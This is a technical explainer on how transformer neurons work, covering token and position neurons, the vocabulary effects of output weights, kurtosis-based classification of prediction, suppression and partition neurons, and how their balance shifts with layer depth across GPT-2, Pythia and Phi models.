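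Newer models contain similar neurons. *Language Model Circuits Are Sparse in the Neuron Basis* (2026) describes neurons for Arabic and Korean grammar and finds language-specific neurons throughout the network. *Language Arithmetics* (2025) finds them mostly in layers 17 to 28 of Llama 3.1. Neither paper finds these neurons mainly in the early layers, where the token families are.

### Position ranges

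Position neurons respond to absolute position and hardly at all to the text. To find them, Voita and colleagues calculated the mutual information between position and whether a neuron is active. This measures how much knowing one reduces uncertainty about the other. For texts of T tokens,

I = (1/T) × the sum over positions p of [f_p log(f_p / f) + (1 − f_p) log((1 − f_p) / (1 − f))]

Here f_p is the share of texts in which the neuron is active at position p, and f is the average of f_p over all positions. They used 2,048-token texts from Wikipedia, mathematics exercises and code, and counted a neuron as positional if its value of I was above 0.05.

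A neuron that is active on a tenth of tokens at every position scores 0. One that is always active in the first half of the text and never in the second scores the maximum, log 2, or about 0.69 with natural logarithms. The cut-off can exclude neurons that respond to a narrow range of positions. For example, a neuron that is active at exactly the first ten positions scores only about 0.03, so it would not count, even though its activation depends only on position.

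The clearest case is in the second layer of the 125-million-parameter model, where ten neurons switch on and off at regular intervals along the text. Their patterns are similar but shifted relative to one another. Together they cover all 2,048 positions, and none is redundant. Later layers can compute a token's position fairly accurately from the combination of active neurons.

Oscillating neurons are the most common positional type in models below 6.7 billion parameters, but larger models have none. The larger models still have neurons that distinguish broad ranges of positions, such as before and after some point in the text. Voita and colleagues suggest that larger models depend less on exact position and more on content.

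Gurnee and colleagues used the same measure in GPT-2 and found position neurons mostly in layers 0 to 2. Each neuron's average activation varies with position, in various patterns across the neurons.

Models can develop positional neurons without position vectors. Voita and colleagues trained two small models on the same text, one with position vectors and one without. Both developed strongly positional neurons, but only the model with position vectors developed oscillating ones, which were absent at 50,000 and 150,000 batches and present at 300,000. *Exploring Context Window of Large Language Models via Decomposed Positional Vectors* (2024) likewise reports that the residual stream differs by position after a few layers, even in models with no explicit position encoding.

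### Models with rotary positions

Most newer models, including Llama and Qwen, add no position vector to the residual stream. They use rotary position embedding (RoPE), which rotates each vector that an attention head compares by an angle that depends on the token's position. The effect on the comparison depends only on how far apart the two tokens are. A neuron in such a model has no direct source of absolute position.

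It does have an indirect one, because each token can attend only to itself and earlier tokens. Peng, Li and colleagues (2026), in *What Makes Position Zero Special?*, give a simple model of this. Suppose the vectors that a head averages all have length 1 and the same cosine α with a common direction, but otherwise point in random directions. If the attention weights are p_1, p_2 and so on, the expected squared length of the average is

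α² + (1 − α²) × the sum of the squared weights

The first token can attend only to itself, so its weight is 1 and the squared length is 1. With equal weights and α = 0.5, the squared length falls to 0.63 at the second token, 0.33 at the tenth and 0.28 at the twenty-fifth, approaching a limit of 0.25. The differences between neighbouring positions soon become too small to use. In Llama 3.1 8B without a start marker, the measured length of the first layer's attention output falls from 0.87 at the first token to 0.66 at the ninth and 0.59 at the sixty-fifth.

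Peng and colleagues found that the feed-forward layers in the first two blocks amplify a signal at the first position, turning the residual stream there into a very long vector that points in nearly the same direction for every text. Attention heads in later layers direct much of their attention to this position, a pattern researchers call an attention sink.

Ruscio, Nanni and Silvestri (2026), in *Where does Absolute Position come from in decoder-only Transformers?*, measured how much adding absolute positions to distance improves predictions of attention scores. They found some absolute position information in Llama, Qwen and Mistral models. It was overwhelmingly concentrated in the first five positions and small after the first 25, as expected from the simple model.

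The two studies reached opposite results in Llama 3.2 1B on whether the attention sink depends on the position or the token. Peng and colleagues removed the start marker and found almost no change from the third layer on, with about 91% of heads still giving more than 30% of their attention to the first position. Ruscio and colleagues replaced the marker with a random uncommon token, and the sink disappeared. When they moved the marker to position 8, the sink moved with it. The studies use different replacements and different averages, but neither difference obviously explains the opposite results. Their results are closer for Mistral 7B, where the sink depends largely on the marker. It is also unclear whether the 105 neurons in GPT-2 medium that respond to the start marker depend on the token or its position, since the marker always comes first.

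Both studies find a strong signal for the first few positions and little after that. They examine attention heads and whole layers, so they don't show whether rotary models have individual neurons for position ranges. Together with the decline in larger OPT models, these results suggest that neurons for exact positions across the whole text are less general than token detectors.

### What the embeddings leave out

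A neuron whose activation depends only on the current token outputs a fixed vector for each token. The model could have included that vector in the embedding, so it is odd that it uses a neuron instead. The same is true of early position neurons in GPT-2. Gurnee and colleagues suggest that token embeddings do not contain all the relevant information about each token, and that unigram neurons act as an "extended" embedding with more capacity.

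GPT-2 uses the same matrix to embed tokens and to predict them, which may be one reason it has neurons that respond to particular tokens. Each token's vector has to describe the token both as an input and as a prediction, and a neuron can add to the input description without changing the prediction. A neuron can also treat " on" and "On" as the same word although their embeddings differ. The embedding enters the residual stream only once, while a neuron can supply information about the token at the layer where it is used.

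Recent architectures provide some evidence for the last reason. *TIDE* (Jaiswal, Hannah and colleagues, 2026) gave every layer access to extra tables of vectors indexed by the current token. At each layer, the model selects a mixture of these vectors or none at all. Trained on the same amount of text, a model with about a billion parameters in its main network predicted both rare and common tokens better than the standard version. The tables also add parameters, so part of the gain may come from extra capacity.

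Jaiswal and colleagues argue that a standard model loses information about which token it is processing. They placed pairs such as "their" and "there" in the same sentences and found that the tokens' vectors stayed close together until the last few layers. These small distances are weak evidence that the model can't tell the tokens apart, because vectors in the stream are usually shorter in early layers, and the normalisation step rescales them before they reach the next component.

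The Chinese company DeepSeek ran a better-controlled comparison in *Conditional Memory via Scalable Lookup* (Cheng, Tian and colleagues, 2026). The researchers added a table called Engram, indexed by the last two or three tokens, and kept the total number of parameters and the computation per token fixed. In a model of about 10 billion parameters, moving roughly a fifth of the parameters that are idle on any given token into the table lowered the loss from 1.7248 to 1.7109. Engram merges variants such as "Apple" and " apple" before the lookup, which reduces a vocabulary of 128,000 entries by 23%. Leaving out this step was one of the most harmful changes the researchers tried.

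Cheng and colleagues attribute the gain to work that the early layers no longer have to do. They cite an earlier analysis of the phrase "Diana, Princess of Wales", in which a standard model's vector at "Wales" represented the country in the first layers and the person only by layer 6. A model with a table can look up such a phrase in one step. In a 27-billion-parameter model with Engram, layer 5 most resembled layer 12 of the standard model. When they tried a single table at different depths of a smaller model, it worked best at the second layer. Token neurons in GPT-2 are also most common at roughly that depth.

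Context matters even for information about a fixed token. *STEM* (2026) tested this in gated neurons, whose activation is the product of a gate and a second value, both read from the stream. Replacing the second value with one looked up from the current token improved performance, while replacing the gate made it worse. Engram also has a gate, which reduces the table's contribution when it does not fit the context. Large models now include lookup tables of this kind. According to *Let the Gate Decide* (2026), DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash has Engram layers in blocks 2 and 15, and *On the Design of Qwen3.8-Next Architecture* (2026) describes a similar gated table.

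If token detectors act as a lookup table, a model with a built-in table should need fewer of them. Cheng and colleagues compared whole layers, so their results don't settle this. A direct test would be to count detectors, using the criteria of Voita and colleagues, in two models that differ only in whether they have the table. Those criteria rely on ReLU activations, so applying them to a newer model would first require a threshold for when a neuron counts as active.

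## How do output weights show which words a neuron promotes or suppresses?

Multiplying a neuron's output weights by the unembedding matrix gives one number for each token in the vocabulary, which together form the neuron's vocabulary effect. Prediction, suppression and partition neurons differ in how these numbers are distributed.

### From the decoding formula to one neuron

The next-token probabilities are softmax(W_U LayerNorm(x)), where x is the final residual stream. Researchers can fold the layer norm's learned scale and shift into W_U. If every vector in the stream also has a mean of zero, the layer norm only divides x by s, the standard deviation of its entries, so the logits are W_U x / s plus a constant for each token.

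Since the stream is a sum, a neuron j with output weights w_out,j and activation a_j contributes the following to the logit of token t:

(a_j / s) × (u_t · w_out,j)

where u_t is the token's vector in the unembedding. The dot product is the entry for token t in W_U w_out,j, and it is the same for every text. The factor a_j / s changes from text to text, but at any one position it is the same for the whole vocabulary. The weights therefore determine which tokens the neuron raises relative to others, and the text determines by how much.

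Suppose a year neuron has a vocabulary effect of 0.8 on " 1970" and 0 on " London" (the numbers are invented). If its activation is 3 and s is 2, it adds 1.2 to the logit of " 1970", which multiplies the odds of " 1970" against " London" by e^1.2, or about 3.3. If its activation is only 0.5, it multiplies the odds by about 1.2. A neuron with an effect of −0.8 on " 1970" and an activation of 3 would multiply them by about 0.3.

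### The promotion account and its amendment

Geva, Caciularu and colleagues used this decomposition in *Transformer Feed-Forward Layers Build Predictions by Promoting Concepts in the Vocabulary Space* (2022) to study how feed-forward layers build a prediction. They first tested whether the lists mean anything to people. Graduate students looked at the 30 highest-scoring tokens of randomly chosen neurons, ten per layer, and noted any pattern that at least four tokens shared. One GPT-2 neuron, for example, had "drinks", "coffee", "tea" and "sushi" near the top. In the 12-layer GPT-2, 37% of the tokens fitted some pattern, compared with 16% for random vectors. In WikiLM, a 16-layer model of Wikipedia text, the figures were 55% and 23%. The results for random vectors show that people find some patterns in noise, but the percentages for real neurons were more than twice as high.

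A whole layer's output was harder to interpret than a single neuron's. Excluding patterns of function words and punctuation, only 12% of the top tokens for GPT-2's layer outputs fitted a pattern, compared with 37% for neurons.

Geva and colleagues then tested whether a token reaches the top of the ranking because neurons push it up or because they push its rivals down. They applied the unembedding to the stream before and after each feed-forward layer, on 2,000 examples, and looked for two kinds of event. In one, the model's eventual prediction moves to first place and stays there. In the other, the leading candidate loses first place. For each event they took the ten neurons that added the longest vectors to the stream and calculated how much each one raised or lowered the token in question. These are the averages for the 24-layer GPT-2:

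| Event | Highest of the ten scores | Mean | Lowest |
|---|---|---|---|
| Token takes first place and keeps it | 8.5 | 1.3 | −4.9 |
| Token loses first place | 4.0 | 0.1 | −3.6 |

Tokens that lose the top rank have a mean score near zero. Geva and colleagues conclude that other tokens overtake them, and that the leading neurons do not suppress them directly. In their account, feed-forward layers work by promoting tokens.

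The data are consistent with more suppression than this conclusion suggests. The lowest score of −4.9 means that some neurons strongly suppressed even the winning token, but stronger positive contributions outweighed them. The ten neurons account for only about 5% of what a typical layer adds, measured by vector length, and the test of winning tokens excluded the last layer.

Geva and colleagues plotted the scores by layer and found that the last two layers of GPT-2, unlike the rest, had strongly negative scores for the leading candidate. They traced the extreme scores to 1.7% of the neurons. Some of these neurons, in the upper layers, promote rare and generally unlikely tokens. Geva and colleagues suggest that these neurons carry the existing prediction forward without changing the top tokens. But because the softmax depends only on differences between logits, a neuron that raises thousands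 of unlikely tokens and lowers the leading one could equally well be described as suppressing the leading token.

Reading only the top 30 tokens also makes a suppression neuron hard to recognise. If a neuron suppresses year tokens and barely affects the rest of the vocabulary, its top 30 tokens are an arbitrary selection from the rest. The year tokens are at the bottom of the list, which the students did not check.

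Gurnee and colleagues examined the whole list and amended the account, arguing that late feed-forward layers build predictions by suppressing concepts as well as promoting them.

### Prediction, suppression and partition neurons

Gurnee and colleagues reused their automated tests for activations to find out which tokens a neuron affects. Each test now measures how much of the variance in the neuron's vocabulary effect a label such as "is a year" explains. They found clear examples of all three families. One prediction neuron raises the scores of whole numbers from 1700 to 2050 and leaves most other tokens roughly unchanged, and one suppression neuron lowers the scores of tokens that contain an open parenthesis. One partition neuron raises the scores of tokens that begin with a space and lowers the rest, which in effect favours starting a new word over continuing the current one.

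The paper contains two year neurons with opposite effects, which are easy to confuse. The opening overview figure shows one that suppresses year tokens, while the figure illustrating the three families shows one that promotes them. The captions are the same in the preprint and the journal version.

Almost all the later-layer neurons with an excess correlation above 0.5 belong to one of these three families. This connects the two ways of describing a neuron, since excess correlation depends only on activations and the families depend only on output weights.

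A person could sort a few hundred neurons by eye, but not the 98,304 in each copy of GPT-2 medium. Gurnee and colleagues therefore used the shape of the distribution. If z_t is the effect on token t, and μ and σ are the mean and standard deviation over the vocabulary, then

skew = average of ((z_t − μ) / σ)³

kurtosis = average of ((z_t − μ) / σ)⁴

A normal distribution has a skew of 0 and a kurtosis of 3. Skew uses cubed deviations from the mean, which keep their sign, so a few strongly raised tokens make it positive and a few strongly lowered ones make it negative. Kurtosis uses fourth powers, which remove the sign and give tokens far from the mean much more weight. Prediction neurons have high kurtosis and positive skew, suppression neurons have high kurtosis and negative skew, and partition neurons have high variance. When Gurnee and colleagues compare positive and negative skew directly,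 they count neurons with a kurtosis above 10.

### A worked example

Suppose a neuron's effects on most of the vocabulary follow a normal distribution with a mean of 0 and a standard deviation of 1. The neuron also raises the years from 1700 to 2050 by 10. If each year were a single token, these would be about 350 tokens, or roughly 0.7% of the vocabulary. The overall standard deviation rises to 1.3, so the year tokens lie about 7.6 standard deviations above the mean. The fourth power of 7.6 is about 3,300, and 0.7% of that is about 23, so the year tokens account for most of the total kurtosis of 26.

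The same calculation for other cases, with changes in units of the background spread, gives:

| Tokens affected | Change | Variance | Skew | Kurtosis | Classification |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.7% | +10 | 1.7 | 3.1 | 26 | Prediction |
| 0.7% | −10 | 1.7 | −3.1 | 26 | Suppression |
| 0.7% | +5 | 1.2 | 0.7 | 6 | Below the cut-off |
| 20 tokens | +10 | 1.0 | 0.4 | 7 | Below the cut-off |
| 0.7% and another 0.7% | +10 and −10 | 2.4 | 0 | 26 | No clear sign |
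| Half and half | +2 and −2 | 5.0 | 0 | 1.7 | Partition |

A partition neuron has low kurtosis because few tokens are many standard deviations from the rest. In this simple model, kurtosis falls below 3 when the smaller part contains more than about 21% of the vocabulary.

The cut-off of 10 is a convention, like the threshold of 0.5 for excess correlation, and it excludes some neurons with a clear function. A neuron that raises all the years by five times the background spread is clearly a year neuron, but its kurtosis is only 6. It would have to raise them by about 6.5 times the spread to pass the cut-off.

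The fewer tokens a class has, the more a neuron has to raise them to pass the cut-off. The ten single digits, with and without a leading space, make up at most 20 tokens in GPT-2's vocabulary, so a neuron would have to raise them by about 12 times the spread. The number of neurons above the cut-off therefore depends partly on how many tokens each neuron affects.

Some neurons, like the "school" neuron in OPT, promote some tokens and suppress others. The skew is zero if the two effects are equally strong and cover equally many tokens. Otherwise, its sign describes only one of the effects.

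High kurtosis also doesn't guarantee that the tokens are related. A single token with a value 30 times the background spread gives a kurtosis of about 19, even if no other token stands out. Avrahamy, Gur-Arieh and Geva (2026), in *Disentangling MLP Neuron Weights in Vocabulary Space*, had to exclude "glitch tokens" because their search for high kurtosis tended to find them. The model hardly saw these tokens in training, and their vectors can be extremely long.

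Avrahamy and colleagues provide some evidence that kurtosis measures something meaningful. Earlier researchers identified neurons in Llama 2 7B and OLMo 7B that strongly promote one concept, and showed that removing them makes the model worse at producing knowledge about it. The median such neuron has a higher kurtosis than 90% of randomly chosen neurons from the same layers in Llama 2, and 95% in OLMo. However, these neurons were known for having coherent vocabulary effects, so their high kurtosis is partly to be expected from how they were selected.

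A neuron with low kurtosis can still have a meaningful output. Avrahamy and colleagues searched for directions close to a neuron's weights that have higher kurtosis, and found that many neurons can be read as mixtures of several concepts. To test this, they removed one such direction from the output weights and had the model describe the remaining vector in words. Tokens for the removed concept became 87% to 90% less frequent, while removing a different direction from the same neuron made them slightly more frequent on average. The test shows that the parts of a vector can be separated, but not how the neuron affects predictions in ordinary text, because the researchers fed the vector to the model in place of a word.

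### Preparing the weights

Before calculating a neuron's vocabulary effect, Gurnee and colleagues rewrite the weights in a form that leaves the model's output probabilities unchanged. Without this step, the vocabulary effect would include quantities that don't affect those probabilities and omit one that does.

The calculation must also include the learned scale of the final layer norm, a vector γ with one multiplier for each entry of the stream. "Folding in" the layer norm means multiplying each column of the unembedding by the corresponding entry of γ, and turning the learned shift into a constant for each token. Suppose a neuron writes 2 to one entry of the stream and 1 to another. Token A has an unembedding weight of 1 on the first entry and 0 everywhere else, while token B has a weight of 1 on the second and 0 everywhere else. Without the scale, the neuron appears to promote A twice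 as strongly as B. If the multipliers for the two entries are 0.5 and 3, it actually promotes B three times as strongly as A.

Geva and colleagues left out the layer norm and checked the effect by comparing the top 30 tokens for each GPT-2 neuron with and without normalising its output weights. The overlap, measured as shared tokens divided by all tokens on either list, averaged 64.5%, or about 23 or 24 of the 30. Leaving out the layer norm usually preserves the broad concept but changes the exact ranking. Dividing a vector by its standard deviation can't reorder the tokens, so the differences must come from subtracting the mean or from the learned scale and shift.

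Gurnee and colleagues also centre each neuron's 1,024 output weights by subtracting their average from each one. Layer norm removes that average anyway, so leaving it in the calculation could make a neuron appear to raise tokens through a component that never reaches the logits.

Finally, they centre the unembedding by subtracting the average token vector. This sets the zero point that separates the tokens a neuron promotes from those it suppresses. Centring alone shifts every entry of W_U w_out by the same amount, so it doesn't change their skew or kurtosis.

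Centring the unembedding does matter for the published results by layer, because Gurnee and colleagues computed those from cosine similarities, dividing each dot product by the lengths of the output weights and the token's vector. Dividing by the length of the output weights does not affect skew or kurtosis, but it keeps a neuron from having a high variance merely because its weights are large. Dividing by the length of the token's vector does change the distribution's shape, since tokens with long vectors no longer stand out, and centring changes those lengths. Cosines therefore describe how well a neuron's direction matches a class of tokens, while W_U w_out describes how far the neuron moves their logits per unit of activation.

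### From weights to actual effects

The vocabulary effect covers only the direct path from a neuron to the logits. *Open Problems in Mechanistic Interpretability* (2025) explains that researchers have to intervene to measure a neuron's effect through later layers, for example by replacing an activation during a run and observing how the output changes.

Later layers can undo what a component has written. *An Adversarial Example for Direct Logit Attribution* (2023) describes a four-layer model in which later layers remove part of an early attention head's output. A calculation based on the direct path would credit the head with effects that never reach the prediction. The paper recommends testing many prompts with different correct answers and checking the result with interventions.

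The problem is worse in earlier layers. Oskin (2026), in *Through the Looking Glass*, trained a 12-layer model with the GPT-2 small architecture and measured how much of an added vector's direction remained at the output. A vector added before the second layer kept about a tenth of its direction, and one added in the last third of the model kept up to eight tenths. For neurons in the middle of the model, the unembedding was also a poor guide to their influence on other components. When Oskin scored what a component writes in terms of output tokens, the scores had no correlation with what the next component reads (−0.02). When he scored both in terms suited to the reading component's own layer, the correlation was 0.28. These results support using vocabulary effects to classify late neurons, but give good reason to distrust those effects in the first half of a model.

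Neurons in the last layer have no later layers to act through, but they still affect the final layer norm. Holding the rest of the stream fixed and differentiating the decoding formula with respect to a neuron's activation gives

change in the logit of t = (1/s) × [u_t · w_out − ℓ_t (x · w_out) / (d s)]

where ℓ_t is the part of the token's logit that comes from the stream and d is the number of entries in the stream. The first term in the brackets is the vocabulary effect. The other comes from the change in s. If the output weights point in the same direction as the stream, activating the neuron makes the stream longer and shrinks all the logits in proportion to their current size. This term is negligible when the output weights are nearly perpendicular to the stream. But it is the main effect of entropy neurons, which, as Stolfo, Wu and colleagues, in *Confidence Regulation Neurons in Language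 Models*, confirm, act on the model's confidence by changing this scale. Their vocabulary effect is close to zero, so the classification by shape misses them.

Output weights also don't show when or how often a neuron fires. A year neuron active on one token in a million gets the same skew and kurtosis as one active before every date. Oskin found that what a unit contributes to predictions depends about equally on its output weights and on when it fires. Its output weights alone narrowed the tokens it might be promoting to about a seventh of the vocabulary, which would be roughly 7,000 tokens for GPT-2. Descriptions based on the predictions a unit contributed to were more informative and helped predict how much worse the model would perform if the unit were deleted. This result covers units of every kind and depth, so the weights may well be more informative for neurons with very high kurtosis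 in the last few layers.

A neuron does not necessarily fire on the words it promotes. In *From Input to Output*, Liu, Li and colleagues (2026) compared the inputs that activate learned features in Gemma 2 2B with the features' outputs, which they measured by intervention. Among features with reliable descriptions of both, 70.7% had an output that differed in meaning from the input.

*Structural Inference* (2025) reports a case where the method failed, though for attention heads rather than neurons. The study measured how each head in a two-layer model responds to small shifts in the training data, and took the sign of the response for a given token to show whether the head promotes or suppresses that token. The heads' average direct effects on the logits had almost no relation to these responses, and even the direction of the relation varied from head to head. This is weaker evidence against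 classifying neurons this way, because a head's internal values can be strongly positive or strongly negative, which makes its average output weights a poor guide to which tokens it raises. This is less of a problem for a GPT-2 neuron, because its activation is never much below zero.

Even in GPT-2, output weights don't always show whether a neuron promotes or suppresses a token, because the neuron's activation can be negative. A prediction neuron with a negative activation suppresses the tokens it normally promotes. Geva and colleagues found that neurons with negative activations are sometimes among the ten that add the longest vectors in a layer. Since the activation can't fall below about −0.17, a neuron can only rank this high with a negative activation if its output weight vector is long or few other neurons in the layer are strongly active.

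In the same paper, Geva and colleagues put the method to a practical test. They searched the vocabulary effects of GPT-2 neurons for words such as "safe", "thank" and "peace", chose ten neurons by hand, all in layers 14 to 23, and fixed their activations at 3 while the model generated text. On prompts selected to provoke toxic text, the share of toxic continuations fell from 58.5% to 30.8%. The weights were therefore a usable guide to the neurons' effect on generated text. But perplexity, a measure of how badly a model predicts text, rose from 21.7 to 25.3, and the researchers did not test ten random neurons with equally high activations for comparison. When an automatic toxicity filter chose ten neurons by their top tokens, the share fell only to 52.7%, so much of the success may have come from choosing the neurons by hand.

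## How does the balance of promotion and suppression change with depth?

The shift from prediction to suppression neurons also occurs in models other than GPT-2 medium. Lad, Gurnee and Tegmark (2024), in *The Remarkable Robustness of LLMs*, found it in 11 models from three families and related it to how far each layer still is from the model's final prediction.

### Five copies of GPT-2 medium

For each of the 491,520 neurons across the five copies, Gurnee and colleagues calculated the skew and kurtosis of the cosine similarities between the neuron's output weights and the token vectors. They then plotted percentiles of both measures for each layer.

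Percentiles are useful because prediction and suppression neurons are a minority in every layer. If 3% of a layer's neurons are prediction neurons and the rest affect no particular tokens, the layer's median skew is near zero, but the 99th percentile is strongly positive. If the 3% are suppression neurons instead, the 1st percentile is strongly negative.

Prediction neurons become increasingly common from about layer 12 of 24 until almost the end of the network, where the balance shifts suddenly to a much larger number of suppression neurons. To see the skew change sign directly, the researchers also plotted it for all neurons with a kurtosis above 10 in the last four layers.

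The results differ little between the five copies. The bands in the plots cover the copies' full range, so a single unusual copy would have widened them. The pattern therefore does not depend on the random seed, although it could still depend on the architecture or training text the copies share.

### Separate embeddings in Pythia

Some neurons in GPT-2 may only appear to be suppression neurons because the model uses the same matrix to embed and unembed tokens. A late neuron that only removes the current token's embedding would also lower that token's logit. In a model with separate matrices, removing the embedding would not necessarily lower the logit.

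Gurnee and colleagues therefore repeated the analysis on five Pythia models with 410 million to 6.9 billion parameters, which have separate embedding and unembedding matrices. They found largely the same pattern, so the shared matrix is unlikely to be its cause. The pattern also can't depend on GPT-2's training text, position encoding or dropout, which Pythia doesn't share, or on running attention before the feed-forward layer, since Pythia runs the two in parallel. But they tested only one model of each size, so the results can't separate the effect of size from variation between seeds.

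The shared matrix may still affect GPT-2's final layer in another way. Lad and colleagues compared the lengths of the vectors that attention and feed-forward layers add to the residual stream. Attention contributes relatively less in later layers, but in GPT-2 its share rises again in the final layer. They suggest that the shared matrix causes this rise, but they did not test that explanation.

### Densities in GPT-2, Pythia and Phi

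Lad and colleagues studied four GPT-2 models, four Pythia models and three models from Phi, a family of small language models from Microsoft. The models have between 12 and 48 layers, so the researchers give depth as a percentage. Prediction neurons appear around the midpoint, are most common at about 85% of depth and become rarer in the last few layers. That peak would be around layer 20 in GPT-2 medium and layer 41 in the 48-layer GPT-2 XL. Suppression neurons are most common in the final layers in every model.

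The proportions vary much more than the pattern. In some Phi models, nearly 15% of the neurons in a layer are prediction neurons and 25% are suppression neurons. The paper gives these densities as 5 to 8 times those in GPT-2 and 3 to 7 times those in Pythia. If the multiples apply to both kinds of neuron, they imply roughly the following:

| Family | Prediction neurons per layer | Suppression neurons per layer |
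|---|---|---|
| Phi | 15% | 25% |
| Pythia | 2–5% | 4–8% |
| GPT-2 | 2–3% | 3–5% |

These figures are hard to reconcile with the paper's statement elsewhere that GPT-2 and Phi have more prediction neurons than Pythia. It is therefore unclear whether GPT-2 or Pythia has the higher density, but Phi has the highest on either account.

Lad and colleagues call the Phi result surprising and note that these models outperform others of similar size. This does not show that having more prediction and suppression neurons makes a model better, because the three Phi models come from one developer and also differ from the other families in training data. The neuron count also depends on the kurtosis cut-off and on how the token vectors are arranged. Both affect comparisons between families more than comparisons between layers of the same model.

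Most neurons belong to neither group. In GPT-2, the implied densities leave over 90% of the neurons in a typical late layer unclassified. The shift from promotion to suppression occurs within a small, easily recognised minority, and the remaining neurons may together have a larger effect on the prediction.

The counts also don't reflect how often neurons are active. Suppose a layer has 200 suppression neurons, each active on one token in 10,000, and 20 prediction neurons, each active on one token in 10. An average of 0.02 suppression neurons and 2 prediction neurons are then active per token, so the layer mostly promotes words despite having ten times as many suppression neurons. Geva and colleagues measured strongly negative scores in the last two layers of GPT-2, which is some evidence that the shift toward suppression also occurs when the model processes text.

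### Matched neurons and matched proportions

Two models can have the same proportions of prediction and suppression neurons at each depth without having any neurons in common. For example, each model could have 160 suppression neurons among the 4,096 neurons in its last layer, but those in one model might suppress years, brackets and pronouns, while those in the other suppress digits, verb endings and place names. Conversely, two models could share 50 closely matched neurons in their last layers while one has 160 suppression neurons and the other has 60.

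The evidence for the depth pattern comes from comparing one curve per model. Lad and colleagues did not match neurons between models, so their results are evidence only about proportions.

Only 1.27% of the neurons in GPT-2 medium are universal, and many of these are token neurons in the first two layers. The figures for GPT-2 suggest that 3% to 5% of the neurons in GPT-2 medium's last layers are suppression neurons. If so, many of them probably have no close counterpart even in a copy of the model trained from another seed. Almost all universal neurons in the later layers belong to the three output families, but this does not mean that most neurons in those families are universal.

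Many different sets of neurons can give the same proportions at each depth, so matching proportions are weaker evidence than matching neurons that two models compute a prediction in the same way. But matching proportions are more relevant to whether models promote words first and suppress them afterwards, because that order does not depend on which neuron handles which words.

The 11 models come from only three families, and models in the same family share much of their design and training data, so they provide fewer than 11 independent confirmations. Gerstner and Schütze note that prediction and suppression neurons also tend to appear in the last layers of OLMo-7B, which has gated neurons.

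### Distance from the final prediction

If prediction neurons produce the prediction, the model should approach its final answer as they become common. Lad and colleagues tested this with the logit lens, which applies the final layer norm and the unembedding to the stream after an earlier layer. The result is a provisional distribution q over the next token. The Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence measures how far it is from the final distribution p:

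KL(p, q) = the sum over tokens t of p_t log(p_t / q_t)

The divergence is 0 if the two distributions are the same, and it is large if q gives little probability to tokens that p favours. For "She was born in", suppose we group the tokens into years, places and everything else (the numbers are invented):

| | Years | Places | Other | KL divergence |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| After layer 12 | 0.1 | 0.2 | 0.7 | 1.00 |
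| After layer 20 | 0.4 | 0.3 | 0.3 | 0.13 |
| Final prediction | 0.6 | 0.3 | 0.1 | 0 |

In the models that Lad and colleagues studied, the divergence falls very little in the first half of the network, then starts to fall steeply where prediction neurons become common. In Phi-1, which has fewer prediction neurons than the other Phi models, the divergence also falls less steeply.

At about 90% of depth, prediction neurons are becoming rarer, but the divergence keeps falling, and in some Pythia models it falls faster. Prediction neurons can't easily explain this late drop, so Lad and colleagues suggest that another mechanism, probably suppression neurons, takes over.

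This is only a correlation, and many other things change in the second half of a transformer. For example, the vectors that feed-forward layers add grow longer, and attention contributes relatively less. Any of these changes would also correlate with the falling divergence. A more direct test would remove the prediction neurons between 50% and 85% of depth and check whether this flattens the curve more than removing the same number of other neurons with similar weights and activation rates. Lad and colleagues removed whole layers, or the whole attention or feed-forward part of a layer, so their experiments do not isolate these neurons.

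Part of the association may also come from the method, because both measurements depend on the unembedding. A neuron counts as a prediction neuron only if its output weights line up with the unembedding vectors of a few tokens, and the logit lens uses those same vectors to decode the residual stream. A model might represent its provisional prediction in different directions until halfway through, then convert it to the unembedding directions. In that case, the logit lens would show almost no progress in the first half, and few neurons there would look like prediction neurons, no matter how much of the prediction the model had already computed.

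Gupta, Yeung and colleagues (2025), in *How Do LLMs Use Their Depth?*, partly avoided this problem by using a tuned lens, which applies a separately trained linear transformation at each layer before the unembedding. In Pythia-6.9B, more than 75% of the top-ranked tokens after the first layer were among the ten most frequent tokens, compared with about a third of the final predictions. About 80% of these early predictions changed by the final layer. Gupta and colleagues conclude that early layers promote common tokens because they lack context, and that later layers replace these tokens.

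These early guesses may be partly an artifact of the lens. The lens is trained to match the model's final distribution, and when the residual stream contains little useful information, it does best by predicting common words. Gupta and colleagues tested for one such bias by training a lens on far fewer examples of the most frequent token. That token still dominated the early-layer predictions, but this does not show that the model itself uses the guess.

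Their results also suggest that the timing of a prediction depends on the type of word. When the final prediction was a determiner such as "the", it first reached the top rank at around layer 5 of Pythia-6.9B's 32 layers on average, compared with closer to layer 20 for nouns, verbs and adjectives. Layer 20 fits the rise of prediction neurons after the midpoint, but layer 5 does not. The difference may be partly because a lens that ranks "the" first almost everywhere will sometimes match the final prediction in early layers. Even so, an average over all tokens can hide large differences in how predictions for individual tokens develop across layers.

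One of their experiments, which doesn't use a lens, supports a change partway through the model. They copied the residual stream at the final position from a sentiment question into the same layer of a run on a multiple-choice question. After a copy in an early layer, the model still answered A, B, C or D. After a copy in a later layer, it answered "positive" or "negative". By that point, the stream already contained the set of possible answers, and the model only had to choose among them.

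### Four proposed stages

Lad and colleagues combine these observations into a hypothesis that transformers process text in four stages:

| Stage | Approximate depth | Proposed function | Main evidence |
|---|---|---|---|
| Detokenization | First layers | Combine the tokens of a word or name | Removing the first layer ruins predictions; attention is mostly to nearby tokens |
| Feature engineering | Up to the midpoint | Build up information about meaning and context | Classifiers can read more from the stream, but the divergence hardly falls |
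| Prediction ensembling | After the midpoint | Turn this information into candidates for the next token | Prediction neurons appear and the divergence falls |
| Residual sharpening | Last few layers | Remove features that are no longer useful and adjust the probabilities | Suppression neurons outnumber prediction neurons |

They describe the boundaries between stages as fuzzy and say that stages can overlap. The neuron counts help define the last two stages, so they aren't independent evidence that these stages exist.

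The layer experiments provide some independent evidence for stages. Lad and colleagues removed single layers or swapped neighbouring ones, without retraining, and report that the models kept 72% to 95% of their original accuracy. Swapping two neighbours usually did less harm than removing a layer, as one would expect if neighbouring layers within a stage do similar work. In all the models, though, removing or swapping the first layer made the predictions nearly uninformative.

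The results for the last layer are less clear, because swapping the last two layers harmed Pythia about as much as disturbing the first layer did, while GPT-2 largely kept its predictions. Both families shift to suppression, so that shift alone does not make the order of the last layers critical. However, the swap is a weak test of the fourth stage because both layers probably contain many suppression neurons. Moving a late layer ahead of the peak in prediction neurons would be more informative.

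There is now causal evidence for the first stage from other models. Busigin and Pinter (2026), in *Inside the LLM Word Factory*, replaced the activations of individual components to find where models combine word pieces into words. They found the same two-step process in 12 models from eight families, but its depth varied with the position encoding. The process took one to five layers in models with rotary positions and five to ten in models with learned position vectors.

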